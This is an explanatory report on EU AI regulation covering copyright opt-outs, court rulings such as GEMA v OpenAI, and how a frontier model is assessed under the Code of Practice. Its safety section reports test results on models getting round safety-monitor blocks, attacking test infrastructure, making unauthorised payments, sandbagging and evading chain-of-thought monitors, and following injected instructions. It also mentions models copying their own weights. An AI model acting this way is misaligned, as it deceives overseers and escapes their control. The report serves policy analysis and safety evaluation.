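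Such a list would help an illustrator much less. If her drawings are on a large image-sharing platform, the platform's name tells her only that the developer took something from a site with millions of pictures. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) reports that the European Parliament has therefore called for an itemised list of every copyrighted work a developer uses, including works that a chatbot retrieves when answering. The Commission thinks a list of individual works would go beyond the "summary" required by Article 53(1)(d), so legislators would probably have to amend the Act to require one.

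An itemised list would also be enormous. At an average of 1,000 tokens per web page, 10 trillion tokens come to 10 billion pages, and the developer would have to identify which contained protected works. Even a complete list would not show how much any one work had influenced the model, which rightsholders might want to know when negotiating payment.

Developers' worries about competition are more persuasive for the proportions of different sources, the filters and the cleaning methods than for the names of the largest websites. The first three are close to a recipe that a rival could copy, whereas any competitor can already crawl the largest websites and could guess many of their names. xAI's argument has some force for a developer that has found a valuable archive its rivals have overlooked. But the template requires only the domain's name, and a rival would still have to pick it out from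 what may be thousands of others.

A search tool could give rightsholders more information while revealing less to competitors. A website's owner would prove ownership, enter the domain and learn whether the developer had trained on its content. Competitors could not use the tool to download the whole list. The Commission already recommends something similar, that developers answer rightsholders on request, but developers have little reason to volunteer evidence to someone who may sue them. The Commission would probably have to make the tool compulsory, and it is unclear whether it could do so by revising the template or whether the Act would have to be changed.

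Researchers could learn more about training data without any new rules if developers named the Common Crawl snapshots they used. Rivals would gain almost nothing because the files are already public. Researchers would still not know which pages a developer had filtered out or how it had weighted the rest unless the developer published its data pipeline, as the Apertus team did.

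## Copyright: the opt-out duty and GEMA v OpenAI

EU copyright law lets AI developers copy most works they can lawfully access, unless the owner has objected. Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to have a policy for finding and respecting those objections. It is still unclear which forms of objection developers must recognise. In GEMA v OpenAI, a Munich court held in November 2025 that the copyright exception does not protect a developer whose model memorises the works. An adviser to the EU's Court of Justice has since taken a more favourable view of training, but that court has not yet ruled.

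### The exception for text and data mining

A developer copies works when it collects and processes training data, and copying normally requires permission. The EU's copyright directive, Directive 2019/790, makes two exceptions for text and data mining. It defines mining as "any automated analytical technique" for analysing digital text and data to generate information, such as patterns, trends and correlations.

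| | Article 3 | Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may copy | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions | Anyone, including companies |
| Purpose | Scientific research | Any |
| Condition | Lawful access to the work | Lawful access to the work |
| Can the rightsholder opt out? | No, not even by contract | Yes |
| How long the copies may be kept | As long as the research needs them, in secure storage | As long as the mining needs them |

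Commercial developers rely on Article 4. A newspaper that wants to stop them from mining its articles must reserve its rights expressly and "in an appropriate manner", which for online content includes machine-readable means. A developer then needs a licence to mine the articles, which it could otherwise copy without asking or paying.

Rightsholders have argued that the legislators, who adopted these rules three years before ChatGPT, never meant them to cover models that can write articles and songs. The AI Act is evidence against that argument, because Article 53(1)(c) requires providers of general-purpose models to respect opt-outs under Article 4(3) of the directive. That requirement would make little sense if Article 4 could never apply to training.

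### What the AI Act and the Code add

Rightsholders could already sue a developer that ignored an opt-out. Article 53(1)(c) adds a duty that a regulator can enforce before anyone has proved an infringement. Providers must have a policy that covers EU copyright and related rights and uses "state-of-the-art technologies" to identify opt-outs. The European Commission's reason for the duty is that vast amounts of text, images and video, some of it protected, go into these models. A single infringement does not automatically breach the Act, but a provider with no working method of finding opt-outs would breach it even if no rightsholder complained.

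The Code of Practice turns this duty into five measures.

| Measure | What signatories promise | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Keep one up-to-date copyright policy and put named people in charge of it | Publishing a summary is only encouraged |
| Lawful access | Do not circumvent paywalls or similar barriers; do not crawl sites that European courts or authorities consider persistent, commercial-scale infringers | Covers only web crawling |
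| Opt-outs | Obey robots.txt and other appropriate machine-readable signals | Which other signals are appropriate |
| Outputs | Take proportionate technical steps against outputs that unlawfully reproduce training content; forbid infringing uses in the terms of use | How effective the steps must be |
| Complaints | Name a contact point and deal with substantiated complaints | No fixed deadline |

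The measures on lawful access and opt-outs apply to crawlers that a signatory runs or has others run for it. The third draft of the Code would also have required signatories to look into how third-party datasets they used had been collected, but the final version dropped this. A signatory can therefore meet its commitments on its own crawlers and still train on Common Crawl pages whose owners had opted out. It would still need a legal basis for copying those pages, because following the Code does not amount to complying with copyright law.

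### How a website opts out

The usual tool is robots.txt, a text file listing the pages on a website that crawlers should not visit. A publisher that wants to appear in search results but not in training data has had to write separate rules for OpenAI's GPTBot, Anthropic's ClaudeBot, Google-Extended and every other company's crawler or control, and add more rules whenever a new developer appeared.

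On 30 October 2026, Kevin Kelley of Anthropic submitted a proposal for a single shared signal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Cornelißen (2026), in *Gemeinsames robots.txt-Signal gegen KI-Training*, gives an example:

```text
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /presse/
```

This website refuses training on everything except its press pages. Under the draft, a general rule that blocks all crawlers does not count as an objection to training. A crawler that obeyed the rule would still stay away, but a company that obtained the pages from someone else might treat them as free to use. Doing so would be legally risky in the EU, where courts, not the IETF, decide what counts as a valid reservation.

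The IETF has not approved the draft, but several companies have promised to follow it. Anthropic is already introducing support, and Google plans to do so in 2027 (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*). OpenAI aims to start "in the coming months" and will keep its existing crawler controls (OpenAI, *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*). Microsoft will let publishers state separate preferences for training and for grounding, in which a chatbot retrieves web pages to answer a question. The draft covers only training, but Google will also apply the signal to grounding in Gemini (Rijo, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*). Meta has made no commitment.

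Alex Springer of SPUR, a publishers' standards coalition, objects that the draft treats training as permitted unless a publisher refuses. Article 4 works the same way, so his complaint is about EU law itself. Paul Bannister of Raptive, which works with online publishers, calls the signal "window dressing" because the companies have not promised to stop buying material from other scrapers or using Common Crawl.

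A robots.txt signal also covers only the website that posts it, not every copy of a work. A songwriter cannot edit the robots.txt file of every site that prints her lyrics, and a photographer depends on the agencies and magazines that publish his pictures to opt out for him.

### The Commission's list and the evidence on crawlers

The Commission began consulting in December 2025 on a list of opt-out signals that signatories of the Code should recognise, but agreement has been slow. In September 2026, Wham's *Copyright & AI* (2026), an article on a technology-industry website, warned that mandating ineffective signals would make AI development harder and more expensive, and urged the Commission to support international standards instead. The following month, Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026), a submission by the open-licensing non-profit, found that there was still no agreed standard and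 proposed one, together with an EU registry of opt-outs. The registry would help songwriters and photographers if it identified individual works and not only websites.

Creative Commons also complains that developers do not respect existing tools such as robots.txt. The available figures are not enough to show whether that is true of the largest companies. ScalePost, a firm that tracks AI crawlers, counted about 1 billion requests over 30 days from crawlers run by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, on more than 50 publisher properties. Abu-Fadel reports that only 0.15% of the requests were for robots.txt.

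That low percentage does not show whether the crawlers obeyed the file. Of 1 billion requests, 0.15% is 1.5 million, or 250 a day for each company on each property if spread evenly over 50 properties and four companies. A crawler needs to check the file only about once a day, so the crawlers could have obeyed it fully, or read it and ignored it. To find out, a publisher would have to search its server logs for requests to pages it had blocked. It would still miss crawlers that conceal their identity, and it could not tell which pages a developer had used for training.

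### GEMA v OpenAI: nine songs in a model

GEMA, the German collecting society for songwriters and composers, sued OpenAI over nine well-known German songs, including Kristina Bach's "Atemlos", Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken", according to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*. GEMA argued that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had memorised the lyrics, since ChatGPT reproduced them almost word for word in response to simple requests. OpenAI replied that its models don't store particular texts, only what they learned from the training data as a whole, and that users are responsible for what they ask a chatbot to produce.

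The Munich Regional Court largely ruled for GEMA on 11 November 2025. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* explains that the court found the models contained the lyrics in reproducible form, and that this was itself a reproduction under copyright law. On this view, lyrics that exist only as probabilities spread across the model's parameters still count as reproduced if someone can extract them. The court found that ChatGPT's answers were further reproductions.

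The court then accepted that the mining exception covers copies made while preparing training data, but not the training of the model itself (Meese, 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*). Mining is meant to extract information about works, such as patterns and correlations. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *A landmark decision in Munich*, the exception failed because a model that retains the lyrics has permanently kept the works themselves.

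The court also rejected the argument that users were responsible for the output. Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit* reports that OpenAI had chosen the training data and designed and operated the models, and that the prompts were too simple to have determined the output. Responsibility would be harder to assign if a user pasted in half a song and asked for the rest.

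OpenAI must stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany, give GEMA information and pay damages. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), the court dismissed one of GEMA's claims, that ChatGPT violated the authors' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them. Grünecker's *AI and Copyright Law* (2025) notes that the judges saw no need to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice. The case is now before the Higher Regional Court of Munich, so the ruling is not final.

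The judgment supports GEMA's claim in *Europe's first landmark ruling on AI* that OpenAI should have acquired the rights to the lyrics for both training and operating ChatGPT, but only for lyrics the models memorised. Some accounts make the judgment broader than this, though the court's reasoning leaves the developer a good defence for the far larger amount of text that a model processes but cannot repeat.

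The reasoning creates a practical difficulty because a developer cannot be sure in advance which works its model will memorise. Famous lyrics are at particular risk because they appear on so many web pages. Removing duplicates from the training data reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. The Code's measure on outputs would not be enough either. A filter that stops ChatGPT from printing "Atemlos" prevents the infringing answer, but the Munich court would presumably still find a copy in the model if the lyrics could be extracted without the filter.

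Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, predict that American courts will adopt a similar test, finding a copy in a model only if the work is straightforward to extract. They consider that result unsatisfying as policy. (Lemley has represented AI companies in some of these cases.) The nine songs would probably meet the test. A developer in the United States could still argue fair use, on which judges have ruled both for and against AI companies.

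### Hamburg and London

Courts in Hamburg have been more favourable to data collectors. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued the non-profit LAION for downloading one of his pictures from a stock-photo agency's website. LAION had compared the picture with its caption while compiling LAION-5B, a public dataset of nearly six billion image links with descriptions. The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed his claim in September 2024 under the exception for scientific research, and the Higher Regional Court dismissed his appeal in December 2025.

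The agency's terms of use prohibited automated downloading. The lower court thought that a prohibition written in ordinary English might count as machine-readable, since software can now understand it. The appeal court held that it did not count in 2021, when LAION made its copy, because nobody had shown that the technology of the time could reliably recognise the objection. The same wording might therefore be a valid opt-out today.

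The Hamburg and Munich rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. LAION copied Kneschke's photograph to compile a dataset, and the Munich court also placed that stage within the text and data mining exception. The Hamburg courts did not have to decide whether a model trained on the dataset would contain the photograph.

The High Court in London did address what a model contains, in *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Getty had accused Stability AI of training its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on millions of Getty's photographs, but dropped that claim during the trial because it could not show that any training took place in the UK. It still claimed that the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had brought into the country. In November 2025, a week before the Munich judgment, the High Court rejected this claim because the model's weights do not store the photographs.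 Getty won only a narrow trade mark claim over its watermarks on some generated images, and later obtained permission to appeal on the copyright question.

The two courts seem to disagree in principle about whether weights can be a copy, but the evidence also differed. The Munich judges had seen ChatGPT produce recognisable lyrics from simple prompts, whereas Getty's remaining claim did not depend on showing that anyone could extract particular photographs. The difference may last, because British courts no longer have to follow the EU's Court of Justice.

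### Like Company v Google at the Court of Justice

Only the Court of Justice can settle the meaning of the directive for the whole EU, and its first case on generative AI arose from a chatbot's summary of a news article. In July 2023 a website owned by the Hungarian publisher Like Company reported that a singer called Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. A user later asked Google's chatbot, Gemini, for a summary. According to Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, Gemini described a pool 25 metres long and 15 metres wide, and critics who feared for the animals, none of which appeared in the original article.

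Like Company relies on a related right that the directive gives press publishers over the online use of their publications, rather than on copyright in its articles. The Budapest court referred four questions on 3 April 2025, according to LexisNexis. Two asked whether training a language model on press articles reproduces them and, if so, whether the mining exception allows it. The other two asked whether a chatbot's answers can reproduce the articles or make them available to the public.

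In his opinion of 3 November 2026 in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited* (Szpunar, 2026), Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the judges not to answer the questions on training, which he considers hypothetical. One reason is that training is not an "online use" and so falls outside the publishers' right. He answered them anyway, but warned that some of his views on hypothetical matters were provisional. He accepts that training involves reproduction but concludes that the mining exception generally permits it. In his view, this neither conflicts with the normal exploitation of works nor unreasonably harms rightsholders, two conditions that every copyright exception must meet.

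His view is hard to reconcile with the Munich court's statement that the exception does not cover training. The two could still be compatible if "generally" allows different treatment of works that a model has memorised. If the judges follow his advice and decline to answer, that question will stay open.

Szpunar attaches conditions to the exception. Developers may not take works from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate libraries, or circumvent technical protection. *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that they must also respect opt-outs. Szpunar accepts robots.txt and Google-Extended as valid opt-outs, and even terms of use if current crawlers can reliably understand them, which comes close to the position in Hamburg. He refers rightsholders who want to check whether a developer has respected their opt-out to the training-data summary, but the large developers' summaries still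 lack the list of crawled websites.

He is stricter about answers based on articles that the chatbot has just retrieved. Under the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), the court's press release on the opinion, such use can infringe the publisher's reproduction right in two situations:

- The chatbot gained access unlawfully, for instance by getting around a paywall.
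- The answer reuses the article's way of expressing things so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original.

Anyone remains free to repeat facts. The provider is responsible for such copying if it is inherent in the provider's business model, or if the provider has not taken credible and effective measures against it. Szpunar also rejected Google's argument that publishers implicitly agree to this use by leaving their articles freely accessible.

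By these standards, Like Company's own example probably fails, because an answer full of invented details can hardly have copied the article's wording. Other publishers have more to gain. A judgment against Google could force it to pay for news content, as Kitson (2026) points out in *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach*. The judges have begun deliberating but have not announced a judgment date.

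### Does the duty follow a model trained abroad?

Getty's difficulty in London would arise in the EU too. Copyright is territorial, so a French publisher cannot normally use French law against copying in a data centre in Texas. Recital 106 of the AI Act is meant to prevent developers from gaining an advantage by training models elsewhere. Under the recital, any provider placing a model on the EU market should comply with the copyright-policy duty "regardless of the jurisdiction" in which the copying for training takes place.

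Critics object that a recital can explain a law but cannot create a duty that the articles do not contain. They also argue that Article 53(1)(c) requires a policy to comply with "Union law on copyright", which was never meant to govern copying outside the EU. On this reading, a provider that trains entirely outside the EU could ignore European opt-outs and still have an adequate policy.

Supporters reply that the Act regulates access to the European market, not copying abroad. The EU already sets conditions for products made elsewhere, and developers that find the conditions too burdensome don't have to sell in the EU. Without the recital, companies that train in Europe would have to respect opt-outs, while competitors that train elsewhere could sell the same kind of model in Europe without doing so.

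The supporters have the better reading of the AI Act. Article 53(1)(c) specifically requires providers to identify and comply with opt-outs, and since most of the largest developers are American, the duty would achieve little if it stopped at the EU's borders. But the recital does not extend copyright itself. If OpenAI ignored the French publisher's opt-out while training in Texas, the AI Office could investigate and fine it for an inadequate policy, but the publisher would get nothing from the fine and would probably have no French copyright claim over the training.

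The Munich ruling offers rightsholders another route. If a model contains a copy of a song, storing the model on a German server makes a copy in Germany, wherever the training took place. This argument covers only works the model has memorised. A company could also move its servers out of Germany, but the answers it delivers to German users could still infringe.

### Should developers pay?

An opt-out lets a publisher refuse to have its works used for training, and so charge for permission. It does much less for people who have little bargaining power or whose works have already been used to train a model. In March 2026 the European Parliament therefore called for fair payment for the use of protected works, in the same resolution that demanded itemised lists. It favoured licensing by sector and rejected a global licence that would let developers train on everything for a flat fee. The resolution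 does not bind the Commission, which has held its own consultation on copyright.

*The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief that Meta paid for, defends the present system. Biga argues that having to license every item would be a major barrier to training, and that countries with strict rules may end up without models that understand their own languages and cultures. Authors would still have copyright claims against infringing outputs. He accepts that the opt-out needs standard, machine-readable forms to work, and that any rule shifts gains from one side to the other.

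His point about outputs is convincing for a case like GEMA's, where the chatbot reproduced the song lyrics. It doesn't help an illustrator who loses commissions to a model that imitates her style without copying a picture, or a news site whose readers are satisfied with a chatbot's restatement of the facts. Supporters of payment most want to address these losses, but copyright has never protected anyone against a competitor who borrows only style or facts.

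Creative Commons proposes a levy that would finance a general fund for open information, without giving individual authors a right to payment. If a levy raised €1 billion a year and the money were divided equally among 10 billion web pages in a developer's training data, the payment would be 10 cents per page, and much of that might be spent on finding the owner. A common fund could instead support archives, journalism or public datasets. But the author of a heavily used work might receive nothing, while organisations that contributed little to the models might benefit.

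Another proposal, from French senators in December 2025, would shift the burden of proof to developers. Once a rightsholder had produced some indication that a developer used a work, the court would presume that it had unless the developer showed otherwise. This presumption might have helped Like Company. Biga regards it as a barrier to data access, and developers with poor records would struggle to rebut it. The Apertus team, or any other developer that had kept a complete copy of its training data, could answer such a claim by searching that data.

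## Safety evaluation and risk assessment: taking one frontier model through the Code

The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains ten commitments that spell out the duties Article 55(1) places on providers of models with systemic risk, from evaluation to incident reporting. A signatory sets its own limits on risk, tests the model against them before release and explains to the AI Office why the remaining risk is acceptable, though the public sees only part of that explanation.

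OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows how this works in practice. OpenAI released it on 3 September 2026 as the most capable model it had broadly deployed, so the model is almost certainly in the systemic-risk tier. The company has published a summary of its risk framework and a long report on the model's safety tests, called a system card.

### The framework and the deadlines

A signatory begins with a Safety and Security Framework that covers all its models with systemic risk. The framework defines tiers of risk, the safeguards each tier requires, the points at which the company runs lighter tests, and who is responsible for what. In it, the company must also estimate when a model will exceed the highest tier its models have reached so far.

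The last column of the table counts from Astra's release date.

| Step | Deadline in the Code | Latest date for Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the framework | Four weeks after notifying the Commission of the model, and two weeks before release | 20 August 2026 |
| Give the AI Office the full framework | Five business days after confirming it | 27 August 2026 |
| Give the AI Office the Model Report | By release | 3 September 2026 |
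| Deliver that report late, after an interim version | 15 business days after release, if the AI Office accepts that the company is acting in good faith | 24 September 2026 |
| Update the report | Every six months for the company's most capable models, with exceptions | 3 March 2027 |
| Review the framework | Every 12 months after release, or sooner if there is reason to doubt it | 3 September 2027 |

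OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the public summary of the full document, and OpenAI also uses it to comply with California's frontier AI law. It does not estimate when future models will reach higher tiers or specify which safeguards apply to each tier. The version for the AI Office must include both. OpenAI has a fair reason to withhold the estimates, since they could reveal its plans to rivals. Omitting the safeguards for each tier is harder to justify, because outsiders then cannot check whether OpenAI did what it had planned for a model as capable as Astra.

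OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an older voluntary policy, partly fills the gap. OpenAI does not deploy a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and at the "Critical" level it also requires safeguards during development.

### The four specified risks

Every signatory must assess four risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN):** the model enables attacks or accidents involving such weapons or materials, for instance by making it much easier for malicious people to develop them.
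- **Loss of control:** people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for instance by automating the discovery of security flaws.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or important decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

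The company must also look for other systemic risks in five areas: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include discrimination, loss of privacy, damage to democratic processes and concentration of power. Each of these risks counts as systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, could significantly affect the EU market and could spread at scale.

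OpenAI's public summary covers only the four specified risks. Its example of severe harm is a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, figures that do not appear in the Code. These figures suit a cyberattack on a power grid much better than a gradual harm such as discrimination. OpenAI must explain to the AI Office how it considered the other risks, but it does not have to publish the explanation.

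### Were fundamental rights pushed aside?

Discrimination and privacy are not among the four specified risks, so a provider has to set acceptance criteria for them only if it decides they are systemic. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, trace the problem to the Act itself. They see no reason to count large-scale discrimination, manipulation or false information as systemic only when the most advanced models cause it. If employers, lenders and online platforms all build on the same biased model, for example, its errors spread through all of them. Hacker and colleagues prefer the Digital Services Act, which explicitly includes negative effects on fundamental rights among its systemic risks.

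The chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the chapter defend a narrower approach in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, and want the Commission to state clearly that the duties concern only risks specific to the frontier. The Commission does not accept that it has left fundamental rights out. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes the Commission's press release on the Code, which gives "risks to fundamental rights and safety" as examples of systemic risk.

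The chairs' reading is closer to the Act's definition. A small, cheap model can discriminate against job applicants as easily as Astra can, so duties on a handful of frontier developers would miss most of the problem. The Act addresses bias in recruitment through its high-risk rules, which would cover the Lyon company's screening tool. But those rules do not apply until December 2027, so the critics are right that the narrow approach leaves a gap for now.

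The chairs' treatment of manipulation is harder to explain, because less capable models can also write propaganda. The best justification is that more capable models are likely to be more persuasive, while there is no similar reason to expect them to be more biased. Risks to fundamental rights are still part of the assessment, but a provider can conclude, in a document that only the AI Office reads, that they are not systemic.

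### From scenarios to tests

For each risk, the company writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. A scenario for cyber offence might describe a small criminal group that uses Astra to find an unknown flaw in hospital software and attacks dozens of hospitals at once. The company then estimates the probability and severity of the harm, in numbers or with a label such as "moderate". OpenAI makes such estimates for three of the specified risks but says it is "still in the early stages" with manipulation. Its public framework does not include the estimates, which belong in the Model Report.

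The scenarios also guide the tests. Under the Code, testers must draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the relevant attackers could, and give it the tools it would likely have in real use. They need access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and the Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Testers must also guard against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms.

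OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes several tests relevant to loss of control. The table shows how often Astra and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, misbehaved.

| Situation | Misbehaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safety monitor has blocked a command | Tries to get round the block | 5% | 0% |
| The model meets a barrier such as an access error | Looks for another way past it | 64% | 19% |
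| A hacking exercise is extremely hard, but the test's own infrastructure contains a shortcut | Attacks the infrastructure | 55.4% | 0% |
| The model does office work in realistic applications | Causes harm such as an unauthorised payment or data leak | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| A message board urges agents to act improperly | Follows the instructions | 52% | 0% |

OpenAI ran these tests without some or all of its usual safeguards and designed many of them to be difficult, so the figures do not show how often the models misbehave in ordinary use. The improvement is still large. OpenAI created the tests with the blocked command and the access barrier after it finished training Astra, so it could not have trained the model on them. It cautions that a model with no failures in one test may still ignore restrictions elsewhere.

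The good results are harder to interpret because Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read. When OpenAI instructed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations, and sometimes carry out sabotage, without being detected. This weakens any safety argument that relies on reading the model's reasoning and makes deliberate underperformance harder to rule out, though it does not show that Astra would do either without instructions.

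### What public benchmarks leave out

Companies had to develop tests like these because most public benchmarks measure something else. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) examined 194,955 questions from six benchmarks. They used a language model to match each question to the capabilities and tendencies that the Code lists as possible sources of systemic risk, and checked the method on 597 questions that experts had labelled.

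On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned hallucination, a model's tendency to make things up, and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. The remaining 7% or so concerned other items on the Code's list. None of the questions tested whether a model could evade human oversight, replicate itself or develop AI autonomously.

The choice of benchmarks largely explains this result. About 59% of the questions came from MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. Prandi and colleagues left out coding and mathematics benchmarks, and their six did not include SecureBio, a specialist safety test that OpenAI and Anthropic already used. The study therefore shows that general benchmarks are a poor basis for complying with the Code, but it does not show that developers had nothing better.

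Newer evaluations have filled some of the gaps. OpenAI's tests of Astra directly measure whether the model respects restrictions and whether it can evade its monitors. Anthropic reports results for Claude Opus 5 from five cyber capability evaluations, two of them newly added, and from tests that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran on a simulated network.

In *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026) propose judging AI agents on their whole sequence of actions as well as the final result. An agent whose rate of unsafe actions reached 20% would get the lowest safety grade, however well it did on other safety tests. They have not yet tested the framework across real uses.

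OpenAI designed and ran most of the tests in the table above itself, so outsiders cannot repeat them as easily as they can public benchmarks.

### When a company must bring in outsiders

The AI Act does not require providers to have their models tested externally. The Decoder reported that the first draft of the Code proposed tests by both the AI Office and third parties. Technology's Legal Edge reports later discussion of dropping external evaluation, but the final Code made it mandatory, though it no longer requires the AI Office to take part. Qualified evaluators with no financial, operational or management dependence on the provider must test the model for each systemic risk before release, unless one of two exceptions applies.

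One exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 or have gone through the full assessment. The new model must not score higher than the reference model on tests of general ability or of the dangerous ability in question, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk, and it must not present a materially different scenario.

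The other exception applies if the company cannot find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. It must then treat the lack of outside testing as an extra source of uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

Astra could hardly count as similarly safe, since it is more capable than OpenAI's earlier models and was the first to reach the Critical level for cyber capability. Claude Opus 5 comes closer on chemical and biological risk, which Anthropic judged to be no greater than that of an earlier model, Mythos 5.

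After release, the company must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version, that version's chain of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards. It cannot retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it can normally delay their publications by no more than 30 business days. The exception for similarly safe models also applies here.

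Under its public framework, OpenAI "may" seek input from outside experts, which is a weaker commitment than the Code's. In practice, OpenAI does use them. Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, tried 1,810 attacks that hide malicious instructions in material an agent reads, such as a web page. OpenAI reports an estimated 8.5% chance that an attack on Astra succeeds within 15 attempts, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

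Anthropic reports that AI safety researchers at METR externally tested its Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 models, and that their findings were consistent with its own. This agreement is stronger evidence if the testers had enough access and time to find what Anthropic had missed, and the Code requires companies to provide both.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

For each of the four specified risks, the Code requires measurable tiers based on what the model can do. OpenAI has published tiers for three of the four risks.

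| Tier | Cyber offence | CBRN | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Help comparable to public sources, or material help with known methods of attack | Little advantage over public information, or minor help for experts | Complex tasks, but below expert level; deceives only when heavily prompted |
| 2 | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | Helps people with basic training create known biological or chemical threats | Expert-level work; can reliably evade detection |
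| 3 | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering of a biological threat without human help | Better than leading experts at most complex projects; monitoring cannot rule out evasion |

The Code also requires at least one tier that the model has not reached. OpenAI says Astra, with the right tools and access, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. By that description, Astra seems to be in Tier 3 for cyber offence, the highest in the public framework. OpenAI would then need a fourth tier, which it may have added in the confidential version.

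The public framework has no tiers for manipulation, although the Code makes no exception for it. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release deals with influence campaigns better than testing before release. This argument has some merit, because a laboratory test can hardly reproduce an election campaign, but a company can still measure how persuasive its model is. Anthropic's published framework for California's law covers the other three risks and AI sabotage, but its announcement does not mention manipulation.

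A signatory may release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable with a safety margin for errors and changes. Otherwise it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and restrict or withhold the model if necessary. OpenAI has sometimes applied such a margin by treating a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees this process. The board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, which OpenAI names as the provider in the EU, also oversees systemic risk.

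The final decision therefore rests with a company that has a commercial interest in releasing the model. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt warn in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that giving providers this much discretion could weaken the limits on AI agents. The Code sets no limit on how likely a catastrophe may be before the risk becomes unacceptable. A company under pressure from a competitor could choose a convenient threshold, and two companies could apply different standards to equally dangerous models.

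Risk labels are especially hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic recently raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", after disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic was candid in making this change, but readers cannot tell how much more likely harm is at "low" than at "very low", or at what point Anthropic would stop a release.

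In the Code's defence, companies must justify their criteria to the AI Office. Following the Code does not prove compliance, so the Office can reject criteria it finds too lenient. A numerical limit might also have become outdated quickly, and experts disagree on how to calculate the probability of events such as a loss of control.

This answer is convincing only if the AI Office has enough experts to challenge a company's reasoning. In their statement, the chairs supported expanding its AI safety unit to 100 people and said nobody there had the job of following developments at the frontier. As the Office receives more Model Reports, it could compare companies' criteria and publish minimum expectations. This would leave companies less discretion without setting one number for every risk.

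### Safeguards and security against theft

A company's safeguards must withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them. OpenAI trained Astra to resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety rules) and to be more cautious with users flagged as potentially high-risk. Before the release, OpenAI said that only a group of testers could at first use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, and that more defenders would get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The Code lists staged access as a possible safeguard. It suits cyber capabilities particularly well because it gives defenders time to fix flaws before attackers have the same tool.

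These restrictions would be useless if someone stole the model's weights and ran a copy without them. The Code therefore requires the company to set a Security Goal that specifies which attackers it intends to stop. These attackers must include outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and major existing infrastructure for cyberattacks. They must also include insiders, which under the Code include an AI model trying to copy its own weights.

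The required measures include a register of every copy of the weights, encryption, background checks and a review of access rights at least every six months. A company may use other measures if they achieve the same aims. The duty does not apply to a model if anyone can download the weights of a more capable one, and it ends when the company publishes the model's weights.

Besides the attackers it names, the Code requires a company to prepare for any others it expects, which could include foreign intelligence services. Some government would very likely want to steal Astra. OpenAI's public summary lists encryption, approval by several people, staff screening and isolated environments, but not which attackers these measures are meant to stop. Leaving that out is reasonable, because it would also suggest which attackers might get through.

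### The confidential Model Report

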